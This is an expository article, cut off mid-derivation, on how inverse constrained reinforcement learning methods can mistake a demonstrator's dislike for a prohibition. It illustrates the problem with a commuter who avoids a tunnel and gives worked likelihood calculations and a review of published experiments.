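# Mistaking a dislike for a prohibition in inverse constrained reinforcement learning

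## Rewards, constraints and learning from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the rules a person obeys from records of how they act. The main clue is usually an option that looks attractive but that the person never takes. For example, a woman who drives to work every day might never use the quickest route, which runs through a tunnel. She may be unable to use the tunnel, perhaps because her van is too tall, a rule may forbid her to use it, or she may dislike tunnels enough to accept a longer drive. On an ordinary morning, she takes the same route in all three cases.

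An observer who wants to predict her route, or advise her on it, has to decide whether she dislikes the tunnel or it is off limits, and either choice can be wrong. If she only dislikes it but the observer concludes that it is off limits, the observer will never mention it, even when an accident blocks every other road and she would be willing to drive through. If the tunnel really is off limits but the observer thinks she only dislikes it, the observer will expect her to use it once it saves enough time, and may send her there. ICRL is prone to the first mistake because most of its methods treat the person's goal as known. Here that goal is a short drive, which doesn't include a dislike of tunnels.

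### Decision processes and constraints

Researchers model such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description of acting step by step. An MDP has a set of states (the junctions where the driver can be), a set of actions (the roads she can take from each junction) and, for each action in each state, the probability of reaching each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Each action in each state also has a numerical reward. For a commuter, the reward might be minus the number of minutes that a stretch of road takes. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

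A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, such as a single drive to work. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of the demonstrator, the person or agent the program is meant to learn from.

A constrained MDP has a second number beside the reward, a cost *c*, and a threshold ε for it. The problem becomes

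$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon ,$$

or in words: choose the policy π that earns the most reward on average, among those whose average cost stays within the threshold. Suppose each passage through the tunnel costs 1 and every other road costs nothing. Leaving discounting aside, a threshold of 0.1 per trip lets the driver use the tunnel one morning in ten, and a threshold of 0 rules it out altogether. At zero the constraint is hard: it removes options outright, whatever reward they would bring. Above zero it is soft, in one of three senses that the literature gives to that word.

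A dislike can be represented within the reward, without a second number. The driver loses an amount *d* of reward whenever she goes through the tunnel, and a gain larger than *d* outweighs that loss. Such a dislike, which lowers an option's value but leaves it permitted, is a dispreference.

### Two inverse problems

Reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes an MDP without a reward, together with a set of demonstrations, and returns a reward function that makes the demonstrated behaviour a good choice. The answer is never unique, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour.

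Most later work on ICRL descends from the formulation in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019). The learner is given the demonstrations and the whole MDP, including its reward, and returns the set of state-action pairs that are most likely to be off limits. The given reward, which papers call the nominal reward, is the task reward, meaning the function that the learner assumes the demonstrator is maximising. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) defends specifying the reward and learning the constraints by observing that most goals have the form "do this task while not doing these other things". A designer can usually write down the task easily, but the list of other things is long and hard to specify.

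A second motive for fixing the reward is that many combinations of a reward and a constraint account for the same demonstrations, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. ICRL makes the problem more tractable by treating the reward as known, though several different constraints may still fit. This assumption is a convenience, and nobody established that designers know what demonstrators want.

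Methods for learning constraints still usually assume that the reward is known. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) assumes observable rewards and unknown constraints. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) also takes the reward as known and leaves the case of an unknown reward to an appendix. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption problematic for real data. In its example, all drivers in a city face the same speed limits and lane boundaries, but one wants the shortest route and another prefers a longer one with better scenery.

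### Why researchers wanted constraints

Researchers had two reasons for wanting a separate notion of constraint, even though IRL can already learn that entering the tunnel lowers a driver's reward.

Safety rules are hard to express as penalties. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians, a requirement that nobody wants the car to weigh against arriving sooner. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case for deep learning, where engineers often enforce a requirement by adding a penalty with a fixed coefficient to the training objective. The coefficient determines how violations are weighed against the rest of the objective, and the engineer has to find out by trial and error how much compliance it produces. In one of their examples, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and finding an acceptable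 coefficient took seven training runs. Sometimes no coefficient works. Suppose the aim is to minimise cos *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* no greater than some limit ε smaller than 1. The solution is where sin *x* equals ε. If a penalty of *k* sin *x* replaces the limit, any *k* below 1 moves *x* to π/2, which breaks the limit, and any *k* above 1 moves it to 0, which makes cos *x* much larger than the limit requires.

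Ramirez and colleagues discuss requirements that a designer already knows, so their argument shows how to write down a rule but has no bearing on whether an observed habit is one. They also limit the argument to non-negotiable requirements and allow that a penalty may be the better tool for a "soft preference".

The other attraction of constraints is that they should carry over to new tasks. Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A penalty learned in one task may not carry over, as Liu and colleagues show with a small example. A short path through a certain state earns 10, a longer path around it earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the longer one. A learner can reproduce this behaviour with either a constraint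 on the state or a penalty slightly larger than 1, say 1 + η. Suppose that in a new task the longer path earns only 9 − 2η. The constraint still makes the agent take the longer path. Under the penalty, the short path is worth 9 − η, which is more than 9 − 2η, so the agent goes through the state that the demonstrator avoided.

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved this formally. They compared learned costs with learned corrections to the known reward, and found that a change in the rewards or in how the environment works can cancel a correction, while learned costs preserve safety wherever the critical regions of the two environments overlap. However, their upper bound on the number of samples needed is larger for learning constraints, by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 when γ is 0.9, ignoring other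 constants.

All of this favours constraints, assuming the demonstrator was obeying one. But if she only disliked the state in Liu and colleagues' example, and by less than 1 + 2η, she would take the short path in the new task. The penalty would predict this correctly, while the constraint, carried over from the original task, would wrongly rule that path out.

### A noisy demonstrator

People do not always take the best option, so a learner needs a model of how they err. Nearly all of ICRL borrows one from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's average behaviour, they choose the one with the greatest entropy, that is, the one that commits itself to nothing further. In this maximum entropy model a trajectory becomes exponentially more likely the more reward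 it earns. With a noise parameter β and a set of constraints *C*, the version that ICRL uses reads

$$P(\xi) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{\beta R(\xi)}\, \mathbb{1}_C(\xi) .$$

Here ξ is a trajectory and *R*(ξ) is its total reward. The last factor is 1 if the trajectory breaks no constraint in *C* and 0 otherwise. *Z* is the product of the other two factors, summed over all trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome, and researchers have since developed variants for settings where outcomes are random.

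The parameter β measures how closely the demonstrator sticks to the reward. If two routes differ in reward by 1, she picks between them at random at β = 0, takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time at β = 1, and takes it more than 99 per cent of the time at β = 5. As β grows without limit, that share approaches 100 per cent. Because β always appears multiplied by the reward, doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. Scobee and Sastry therefore omit β from their notation and assume the reward already has the right scale. Treating the task reward as known thus means assuming knowledge of how strongly the demonstrator cares about it, as well as how she ranks the options.

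Ziebart and colleagues built the maximum entropy model to learn preferences, and tested it on over 100,000 miles of GPS traces they collected from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They assumed that each driver balances time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors. A model that predicted the fastest route matched at least 90 per cent of the driven distance on only 43 per cent of the test trips. The maximum entropy model, which learned weights for features such as road type and left turns, did so on 53 per cent. Part of the fastest-route model's shortfall must come from its crude estimates of travel time, which it based on the speed of each road. Still, a learner that assumed the drivers' entire task was speed would have seen them repeatedly pass over the predicted route, and a prohibition would have been a poor explanation for their choices.

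### Four reasons and two errors

The commuter may avoid the tunnel for several reasons. Her van may not fit. Someone else may forbid it, as when the city bans vehicles like hers. She may have made a rule for herself after a bad experience, which she follows without considering each morning whether the detour is worth the time. Or she may weigh her dislike of the tunnel against the extra minutes every morning and decide to take the detour. A self-imposed rule often begins as a dislike, and she can drop it at any time, but while she keeps it she does not weigh it against anything.

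ICRL usually counts physical impossibility, imposed rules and self-imposed rules alike as constraints. Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviours that would be "infeasible or prohibited". Their example is a car that may not exceed 100 km/h because of a speed limit and cannot accelerate beyond 4 m/s² because of its engine. Anwar and colleagues give both safety rules and physical laws as examples of hard constraints. Liu and colleagues add constraints "inherent to the expert's own experience", which could include rules that people set themselves. This grouping does no harm when predicting whether the driver will take the tunnel tomorrow, since each kind of constraint puts the probability at zero. But it loses information about when the driver will stop avoiding the tunnel and whether anyone else has to avoid it.

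The line between a prohibition and a dislike is less clear than the definitions suggest. Anwar and colleagues introduce their method with an illustration in which an expert takes the longer of two bridges because a lion is on the shorter one, and the learner rightly concludes that the short bridge should be avoided. But the expert is able and allowed to cross the short bridge, and avoids it only because crossing is extremely dangerous. Treating a danger that severe as a prohibition is harmless. Problems start when a learner also treats as prohibited the things a person dislikes but would sometimes accept.

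In the maximum entropy model, a dislike of size *d* for the tunnel multiplies the odds of the driver taking it over any other given route by *e*^(−β*d*). This factor may be tiny but is never zero, so a large enough gain in reward restores the odds. A hard constraint sets the odds to zero regardless of reward. A learner mistakes a dislike for a prohibition when the driver loses only a finite *d* in the tunnel but the learner returns a constraint set *C* that contains it. The tunnel is then a false constraint, meaning one that the driver is not under. The opposite error, mistaking a constraint for a preference, occurs when the tunnel does belong to *C* but the learner returns a finite *d*.

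IRL tends to mistake a constraint for a preference, because it can return only a reward. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping because she never notices the cheaper, fuller packet beside it, so she effectively has one option. A robot that assumes she had both options infers that she likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In their simulations on small grids, mistakes about the available options often did no harm, with a median loss of zero, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of what it should have. Standard ICRL tends to make the opposite error. It holds the task reward fixed and does not estimate *d*, so a dislike missing from that reward can appear in its output only as a constraint.

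## How constraint inference turns an unexplained avoidance into a prohibition

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm compares the trips a demonstrator made with the trips expected from the task reward if nothing were off limits. An option that is common among the expected trips but absent from the real ones becomes a candidate constraint. Later researchers replaced much of the algorithm but kept this comparison.

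### The algorithm

The algorithm needs the MDP with its reward, the demonstrations, a list of candidate constraints and a stopping threshold. Each candidate rules out one state, one action or one feature (a property that some steps have and others lack). For the commuter, a candidate might rule out a particular junction, all U-turns or every underground road.

For each candidate constraint, the algorithm first calculates *P*, the expected share of trajectories that would break it at least once. In the maximum entropy model, the reward determines the probability of every trajectory, so the algorithm can find *P* by adding up the probabilities of the trajectories that break the constraint. Ziebart and colleagues' procedure for expected feature counts includes repeat visits, but a single visit is enough to break a constraint, so Scobee and Sastry changed the procedure to count each violating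 trajectory once.

The algorithm then discards every candidate constraint that any demonstration violates and selects the remaining one with the largest *P*. If even one trip in a thousand goes through the tunnel, the algorithm will not infer that the tunnel is prohibited. Scobee and Sastry list this strictness as a drawback and suggest that later work should allow for constraints that people occasionally violate.

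Selecting the largest *P* maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, meaning the probability that the model gives to them. For *N* independent demonstrations and a constraint set *C* that none of them breaks, with the noise parameter absorbed into the reward, the likelihood is

$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\xi_i)} .$$

The reward and the demonstrations are fixed, so the product is the same for every *C*. A constraint can change only *Z*(*C*), the sum of *e*^*R* over all the trajectories that remain permitted. Removing trajectories with a combined share of *P* shrinks that sum to (1 − *P*) times its former size. The logarithm of the likelihood therefore rises by

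$$-N\ln(1-P), \qquad\text{or}\qquad -\ln(1-P)\ \text{per demonstration.}$$

The gain grows with *P*, so the best single constraint is the one that rules out as much expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the demonstrator did. Scobee and Sastry also assume that all candidates are equally probable beforehand, so the most probable constraint is the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. A designer who knows that tunnel bans are rare can use that knowledge only by removing the tunnel from the list of candidates.

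One constraint seldom accounts for everything, so the algorithm repeats the process. It adds the selected constraint to its set, removes the trajectories that the constraint forbids, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and searches again. It chooses constraints greedily, one at a time, because finding the best combination directly is computationally intractable for large problems. Scobee and Sastry prove that after two rounds the algorithm has ruled out at least 75 per cent as much expected behaviour as the best possible pair would, and that this figure never falls below about 63 per cent, however many rounds follow. The guarantee covers how much behaviour is ruled out, but does not establish whether the constraints are real.

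Ruling out nearly any unused option makes the demonstrations a little more likely, so the loop needs a stopping rule. Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of trajectories is from the observed one, and stop when the next constraint would reduce it by no more than a threshold. For a constraint that no demonstration breaks, the reduction is exactly −ln(1 − *P*), where *P* is the predicted probability that a trip breaks it. They set the threshold at 0.1, which corresponds to *P* = 1 − *e*^(−0.1), or about 0.095. The algorithm therefore marks an option as prohibited if it is predicted to appear on more than about 9.5 per cent of trips but appears in none of the demonstrations.

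### Twenty mornings without the tunnel

Suppose the commuter has three ways to work. The tunnel takes 10 minutes, the main road 12 and the ring road 15. The learner assumes that she cares only about time and loses 0.5 units of reward per minute. In 20 recorded ordinary trips, she took the main road 16 times and the ring road 4 times, and never took the tunnel.

| Route | Minutes | Reward | Expected share, no constraint | Expected share, tunnel ruled out |
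|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 10 | −5 | 69% | 0% |
| Main road | 12 | −6 | 25% | 82% |
| Ring road | 15 | −7.5 | 6% | 18% |

The tunnel is the only one of the three routes missing from the record, so it is the only candidate for a constraint. Without the constraint, the model gives the tunnel a share of 0.690. Ruling it out therefore raises the log-likelihood by −ln(0.310), or 1.17 per trip, which is nearly twelve times the threshold. Over 20 trips the increase is 23.4, which makes the record about 15 billion times more probable with the constraint than without it. The predicted shares also match the record much better. The constrained model expects about 16 trips by the main road and 4 by the ring road, and she made 16 and 4.

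The learner can infer that the tunnel is prohibited even when it is not the quickest route. If the tunnel took 15 minutes, the same as the ring road, the learner would still predict its use on 15 per cent of trips and would still classify it as prohibited. The learner would stop inferring a prohibition only if the tunnel took more than about 16 minutes.

The figure of 15 billion compares two explanations of the record: either the tunnel is off limits, or nothing is off limits and she cares only about time but happened to choose a slower road 20 times in a row. The calculation rightly rejects the second explanation, but that doesn't establish the first, because a dislike of tunnels would also explain the record and the calculation leaves out that possibility.

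Multiplying the gain by 20 makes matters worse. The multiplication is valid if each morning's departure from the best route is random and independent of the others, as the maximum entropy model assumes. But a dislike that is missing from the reward is the same every morning, so the learner counts its effect 20 times as if the departures were independent.

Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, turned the same comparison into a statement of confidence. They consider the case where there is at most one constraint, and ask how probable it is that the best candidate is real. If *p* is the probability assigned to the constraint beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

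$$P(\text{constraint}\mid \text{no violation in } N \text{ trips}) = \frac{p}{p+(1-P)^N(1-p)} .$$

The printed version of the formula has a minus sign in the denominator, where Bayes' rule requires a plus. The term (1 − *P*)^*N* is the chance that an unconstrained demonstrator would avoid the option every time by coincidence. Someone who initially sees a 1 per cent chance that the tunnel is off limits will, after 20 trips, see only about a 7 in a billion chance that it is allowed. That confidence would be justified if prohibition and coincidence were the only possible explanations.

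Stocking and colleagues want to use constraint inference in a setting where other explanations for an avoidance are likely. They hope to find out why a patient has low back pain by watching the patient stand up from a chair and inferring which combinations of joint positions the patient avoids. They intend to identify "both physical and pain-related constraints on movement". But a stiff hip cannot go past a certain angle, while a patient who finds an angle painful may well accept the pain to catch a falling cup. A clinician would want to know whether the patient is unable to reach a position or avoids it because it hurts, and the algorithm returns the same kind of result for both. The application is only a proposal so far, and their experiments used simulated pendulums.

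### Inferring a ban from a better alternative

Another method infers constraints without expected shares, by examining alternatives one at a time. If a demonstrator is known to choose the best permitted option, any option that would have scored higher than the one chosen must have been prohibited.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) builds a method for robots and vehicles on this argument, using a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise. For each demonstration, the program generates lower-cost trajectories that have the same start and goal and obey the known physics, and labels them all unsafe. It then searches for maps of safe and unsafe cells in which every unsafe trajectory passes through at least one unsafe cell and no demonstration passes through any. If no such map exists with a particular cell marked safe, the program lists that cell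 as guaranteed unsafe.

A grid of 25 cells has over 33 million possible maps. Four demonstrations alone reduced these to 256, and adding the lower-cost trajectories reduced them to 3. No further task on that grid could have distinguished between the remaining three, so even a correct cost function did not fully determine the constraint.

In the commuter's case, the tunnel route is quicker than the main road and, outside the tunnel, follows roads she uses. The unsafe cell must therefore lie in the tunnel, and the program would list it as guaranteed unsafe. This guarantee depends on the cost function being hers. Chou and colleagues take that function as known because, if a constraint may also be a penalty, it is unclear whether a demonstrator moved to avoid the penalty or to reduce the true cost. Assuming the cost function removes this ambiguity from the program's inference, but the demonstrator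 may still have had either motive.

Zhang and colleagues formally prove the argument as Lemma 1 of their 2026 paper. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe how the reward and the constraints balance at an optimum. It takes short stretches of a demonstration, perturbs the actions at random and uses a learned model of the environment to predict what would have followed. It adds each variation's predicted reward to an estimate of what the agent could still earn afterwards, and keeps the variations whose total is higher than the original's. A neural network then learns to mark the kept variations as violations.

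The lemma applies when the demonstrator is a perfect optimiser and the predictions are exact. Its proof runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose an alternative earns more reward than the demonstrator's own course from the same point, and breaks no constraint.
2. Continue it in the best permitted way until the end. The result is a complete permitted course of action that earns more than the demonstrator did.
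3. The demonstrator's course earns the most reward of any permitted one. This contradicts step 2, so the alternative must break a constraint.

The third step uses the correctness of the reward. It requires that the demonstrator maximise the same function that the learner used in step 1 to decide which alternative was better. Suppose instead that she maximises the given reward minus a dislike that the learner has left out. Write *R*(ξ) for the total given reward of a course of action and *G*(ξ) for its total dislike. Her choice ξ* is then the best permitted course by the measure *R* − *G*, and any permitted alternative ξ satisfies

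$$R(\xi)-R(\xi^*) \;\le\; G(\xi)-G(\xi^*) .$$

If an alternative has a higher given reward than her own choice, either it is off limits or she dislikes it more than her choice, by at least the reward she passed up. The tunnel earns 1 unit more than the main road, so either something bars her from it or she dislikes it at least 1 unit more than the main road, where 1 unit is worth two minutes of driving. Leaving out the dislike removes the second possibility, so the lemma implies that the tunnel is prohibited.

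Both groups allow for imperfect demonstrators. Chou and colleagues let a demonstration's cost exceed that of the best permitted trajectory by up to some fraction. In a test with people steering a simulated car, they treated alternatives with less than 90 per cent of the demonstrated trajectory's cost as certainly unsafe, and those between 90 and 100 per cent as unsafe with a probability that fell as the cost rose. If the commuter's trip by the main road takes 12 minutes, this rule would make any route under 10.8 minutes certainly unsafe, including the 10-minute tunnel. A tolerance large enough to avoid marking the tunnel unsafe would apply to every other alternative too, and Chou and colleagues warn that little can be learned when the tolerance is large. This kind of allowance suits a driver who is a little careless everywhere, but the commuter's departures from the best route all involve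 one road.

Zhang and colleagues describe the conditions of their lemma as sufficient and do not expect them to hold exactly. They checked the selection rule against the true constraints on five simulated walking robots. On three robots, every variation the rule selected contained a violation, and on the other two at least 92 per cent did. This is good evidence that the learned model of the environment and the estimates of future reward are accurate enough, but the test did not cover omitted dislikes, because the simulated demonstrators had none.

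### Other ways to infer a constraint that isn't there

Omitting a dislike from the reward function is only one source of false constraints. Even with the correct reward function, a learner can infer false constraints if it has too few demonstrations, assumes the wrong level of consistency in the demonstrator's behavior, or has too many candidate constraints to choose from.

The threshold applies to the gain per demonstration, so it does not account for the number of demonstrations, which causes trouble when data are scarce. Scobee and Sastry chose a per-demonstration threshold because the likelihood of a whole set depends on its size. But an option whose expected share is exactly at the threshold will be missing from *N* demonstrations by chance with probability *e*^(−0.1*N*). That probability is 37 per cent for 10 demonstrations, 14 per cent for 20, and negligible for 100.

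Inferring constraints from a single trip can give absurd results. Suppose a driver who has no objection to the tunnel takes the main road one morning, which she would do a quarter of the time. The tunnel's gain is 1.17, which is above the threshold, so the algorithm prohibits it. Removing the tunnel raises the ring road's expected share from 6 to 18 per cent. This gives the ring road a gain of 0.20, and the algorithm prohibits that too. It has now inferred from one drive that the main road is the only legal way to work. The second mistake follows from the first because each constraint shifts expected behaviour onto the remaining options.

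The assumed noise level can also produce false constraints. Suppose another commuter has the same three routes but loses 2 units per minute instead of 0.5. She takes the tunnel on 98 per cent of mornings, and there is a 70 per cent chance that she takes it on all 20. A learner that still assumes 0.5 predicts that she will take the main road a quarter of the time. If she never does, ruling out the main road raises the log-likelihood by 0.29 per trip. But she avoids it only because it is slower, and she chooses the fastest route more consistently than the learner assumes.

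The list of candidates matters because adding a constraint that no demonstration breaks never lowers the likelihood and may raise it. If the learner may forbid any set of state-action pairs, the likelihood is always highest when it forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do. Scobee and Sastry discuss three ways to prevent this: restricting the list to plausible constraints, penalising large constraint sets, and adding small constraints one by one until the gain is too small. They chose the third. Stocking and colleagues recommend candidate regions of equal size, because a larger region can "explain away" more of a demonstrator's imperfect behaviour and so bias the inference.

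The remedies for these problems do little for the commuter who dislikes tunnels. Observing more ordinary trips makes it less plausible that she avoided the tunnel by chance, so the apparent case for a prohibition grows from 23.4 units after 20 trips to 117 after 100, unless she uses the tunnel even once. Adjusting the noise level doesn't remove the apparent prohibition either. A learner that assumed she was indifferent to time would expect her to take each route on a third of trips, and ruling out the tunnel would still gain 0.41 units per trip. A shorter list of candidate constraints helps only if the designer already knows that she is allowed to use the tunnel.

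### A neural network in place of the list

Realistic problems have too many states and actions to list, so Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted). The network can represent almost any constraint, which makes the problem of too many candidate constraints severe.

Training alternates between two steps. First, reinforcement learning produces a policy that earns as much of the given reward as it can under the current constraints. Then the program compares that policy's trajectories with the demonstrator's and adjusts the network to give higher values to what the demonstrator did and lower values to what the policy did. If the policy drives through the tunnel and the demonstrator never does, the tunnel's value falls until the policy stops using it. As in Scobee and Sastry's algorithm,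 the options likely to be judged forbidden are those that earn high reward but don't appear in the demonstrations.

To keep the network from forbidding everything unfamiliar, Anwar and colleagues subtract a penalty from the training objective. The penalty is proportional to the total shortfall of the network's outputs below 1, so the network should keep only constraints that improve the fit by more than they add to the penalty. This helps remove incidental constraints that come from limited data. But forbidding the tunnel improves the fit more than almost any other constraint could, because the tunnel is the option the time-minimising policy is most likely to choose. The improvement is just as large when the demonstrator merely dislikes the tunnel as when the city has closed it, so a penalty high enough to remove the false constraint would also remove a real ban on the same road.

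One of Anwar and colleagues' experiments uses constraint inference to repair a faulty reward. An agent on a rectangular track earns 3 points each time it drives onto a marked tile, and the designer wants it to complete laps. An agent that simply maximises points moves back and forth on one tile and outscores the expert, who drives laps. The method learns constraints that prevent this. The inferred prohibition compensates for a reward that doesn't match what the designer wants, which is a good result if the aim is an agent that drives laps. Anwar and colleagues do not sharply separate preferences from prohibitions. In discussing related work, they describe user preferences, in their setting, as "constraints imposed by an expert on itself".

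### What the experiments could detect

Scobee and Sastry first tested their algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid, where a simulated agent had to get from one corner to another by a short path. The true constraints included all three kinds (state, action and feature). With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, every constraint the algorithm returned was real. It missed some, such as a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for that goal would rarely make that move anyway. They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, repeated each setting ten times, and recorded the false positive rate, meaning the share of returned constraints that were not real. The rate rose as the threshold fell and dropped as demonstrations were added. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the data closely even though many of the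 constraints were false.

The value of 0.1 comes from this experiment, where it gave few false positives and a reasonable fit. The simulated agents' only goal was a short path, and the learner was given that goal. So the threshold was tuned to guard against coincidence, in a setting where the agents had no preferences that the learner lacked.

In the other test, sixteen volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle in the middle of the floor, which Scobee and Sastry divided into squares one foot wide. The algorithm found the obstacle, marking only some of the squares it covered but enough to make the rest unlikely to be visited. The algorithm also wrongly placed constraints on three empty squares. Scobee and Sastry note that a lower threshold would have caught more of the obstacle at the risk of more such errors.

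For this test, they first recorded people crossing the room without the obstacle, then used IRL to fit a distance-based reward to those walks instead of assuming one. This partly remedies the reverse error of reading a dislike as a prohibition. A reward fitted to earlier behaviour can account for habits people already had, so the algorithm attributes only later changes to new constraints. In the commuter's case, records from before a suspected closure would show whether she already avoided the tunnel.

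The remedy covers only the preferences that the reward has terms for. A reward based on distance can capture how strongly people prefer short paths, which helps to set the noise level, but not anything else they might care about. Walks through an empty room could not have revealed how much space people like to leave around an object. A wish for extra room might explain some of the spurious squares, but so might chance or the coarse grid, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Chou and colleagues also used human demonstrations, in a driving simulator, and these gave the largest error of all their experiments. They attributed this to wrong labels on some trajectories, which they expected with imperfect drivers.

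Anwar and colleagues measured the reward that agents earned and how often they violated the true constraints. Both measures proved useful when they transferred constraints learned from a four-legged robot to two new agents, a simple point-like robot that had to move in a circle and a copy of the original with two disabled legs. They compared their method with an ordinary classifier and a variant of imitation learning. Both alternatives produced agents that committed no violations but earned less than one trained without any constraints, so Anwar and colleagues concluded that the two alternatives had forbidden too much. On the original robot, the imitation variant had performed as well as an expert, so its surplus constraints did not visibly reduce performance until the task changed.

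Zhang and colleagues ran a test that seems closer to the problem of a wrong reward. They replaced the exact reward with a neural network's approximation and tested their method on five walking robots, averaging over ten runs. One version of the network learned only to predict the reward's value. Another also learned how the reward changes when the state or action changes slightly, which is information their method uses. The second version led to fewer violations per 1,000 steps on all five robots. On one robot, violations fell from 133.5 to 51.1, close to the 54.3 with the exact reward. On another, they fell only from 89.4 to 67.0, compared with 15.3 with the exact reward.

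The learned reward in this test closely approximates the one the demonstrators maximised and omits nothing they cared about. The main measure also counts only violations, which occur when the agent breaks a real constraint that the learner missed. A false constraint just keeps the agent away from places where it was free to go, which can even reduce the count. For example, in an ablation in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained the network on the higher-scoring variations alone, and it rejected every move in a separate collection of mostly imperfect behaviour. Two of the five robots then recorded no violations but earned slightly negative rewards.

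They also report the reward earned, which false constraints should reduce but missed constraints can raise, because an agent that ignores a rule may earn more. On the robot with 133.5 violations, the cruder learned reward led to an average return of 3,126, while the method with the exact reward averaged 2,338 and had far fewer violations. A change in return therefore combines the effects of both kinds of mistake.

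Zhang and colleagues also report a more suitable measure. They calculated the share of moves in the separate collection that the learned constraint allows, and compared it with the share that the true constraint allows. The full method allowed too few moves on all five robots. In the worst case it allowed 24 per cent when the true constraint allowed 45 per cent, so it must have wrongly forbidden at least 21 per cent of the collection. These false constraints arose with the exact reward, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many more would appear if the reward omitted something.

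In the grid world, pendulum and walking robot experiments, the simulated demonstrator maximised the same reward function that the learner was given, subject to a constraint the researchers had set. Apart from chance and approximation errors, every attractive option the demonstrator avoided was therefore prohibited. A learner that treats all avoidance as prohibition can get a perfect score under these conditions, so the tests can't show whether a learner mistakes dislikes for prohibitions. To detect this error, researchers would need to give the demonstrator a dislike, withhold it from the learner, and count how many permitted options the learner wrongly treats as forbidden.

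## Why behaviour in one task cannot tell a dislike from a prohibition

The odds of 15 billion to one in favour of a tunnel ban came from comparing the ban with complete indifference to tunnels. Almost all of that advantage disappears when the ban is compared with a dislike of tunnels instead.

### The ban against a ten-minute dislike

Suppose the commuter dislikes the tunnel as much as 10 extra minutes of driving. At 0.5 units of reward per minute, the dislike lowers the tunnel's reward from −5 to −10 and leaves the other two roads unchanged. The maximum entropy model then predicts nearly the same choices of road as it would if the tunnel were banned.

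| Route | Expected share, tunnel banned | Expected share, tunnel disliked | Trips recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 0% | 1.5% | 0 |
| Main road | 81.8% | 80.6% | 16 |
| Ring road | 18.2% | 18.0% | 4 |

She would make 20 trips without using the tunnel about 74 per cent of the time with this dislike, and always under a ban. Both explanations predict the same split between the main road and the ring road on trips that avoid the tunnel, so the record is only about 1.35 times (1/0.74) as likely under the ban as under the dislike. An observer who initially thought such a dislike four times as likely as a ban would still think it about three times as likely. The record is more than 10 billion times as likely under either explanation as it would be if she were indifferent to the tunnel.

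Two hundred trips without the tunnel would be better evidence of a ban. A commuter with a ten-minute dislike would use the tunnel three times in 200 trips on average, and would avoid it on all 200 only about 5 per cent of the time. Such a record would therefore be about 20 times as likely under a ban as under the dislike, while a single use of the tunnel would refute the ban.

But the factor of 20 applies only to a dislike of that size, and the learner isn't given the size. Against a dislike worth 15 minutes, the same 200 trips favour the ban by a factor of 1.28, and against one worth 20 minutes, by 1.02. Every further 4.6 minutes of dislike multiplies the number of trips needed to reach a given factor by ten. As the dislike grows, the probability of a record without the tunnel approaches its probability under the ban but never reaches it. A learner that picks the most likely explanation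 of such a record will therefore choose the ban over any finite dislike, however small the margin.

Any evidence that distinguishes a dislike from a ban comes from the commuter's lapses, the mornings when she takes a route that she herself considers worse. The more consistent commuter of the previous section, who loses 2 units per minute, would take the tunnel about once in nine million mornings if she had the same ten-minute dislike. A demonstrator who never errs would take the main road every morning under either a ban or any dislike worth more than two minutes. Her record has probability 1 under both explanations, so the ratio of the two probabilities is still 1 after 20 million trips.

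### Limits and prices

The same ambiguity arises in any task where a limit on some cost holds the demonstrator back. Write *J*ᵣ(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, *J*꜀(π) for its expected total cost, and *H*(π) for its entropy, or the spread of its choices. A noisy demonstrator of the maximum entropy kind behaves as if she maximised *J*ᵣ + *H*. If she must also keep her cost within a limit ε, the standard tool is the Lagrangian, which replaces the limit with a price λ per unit of cost:

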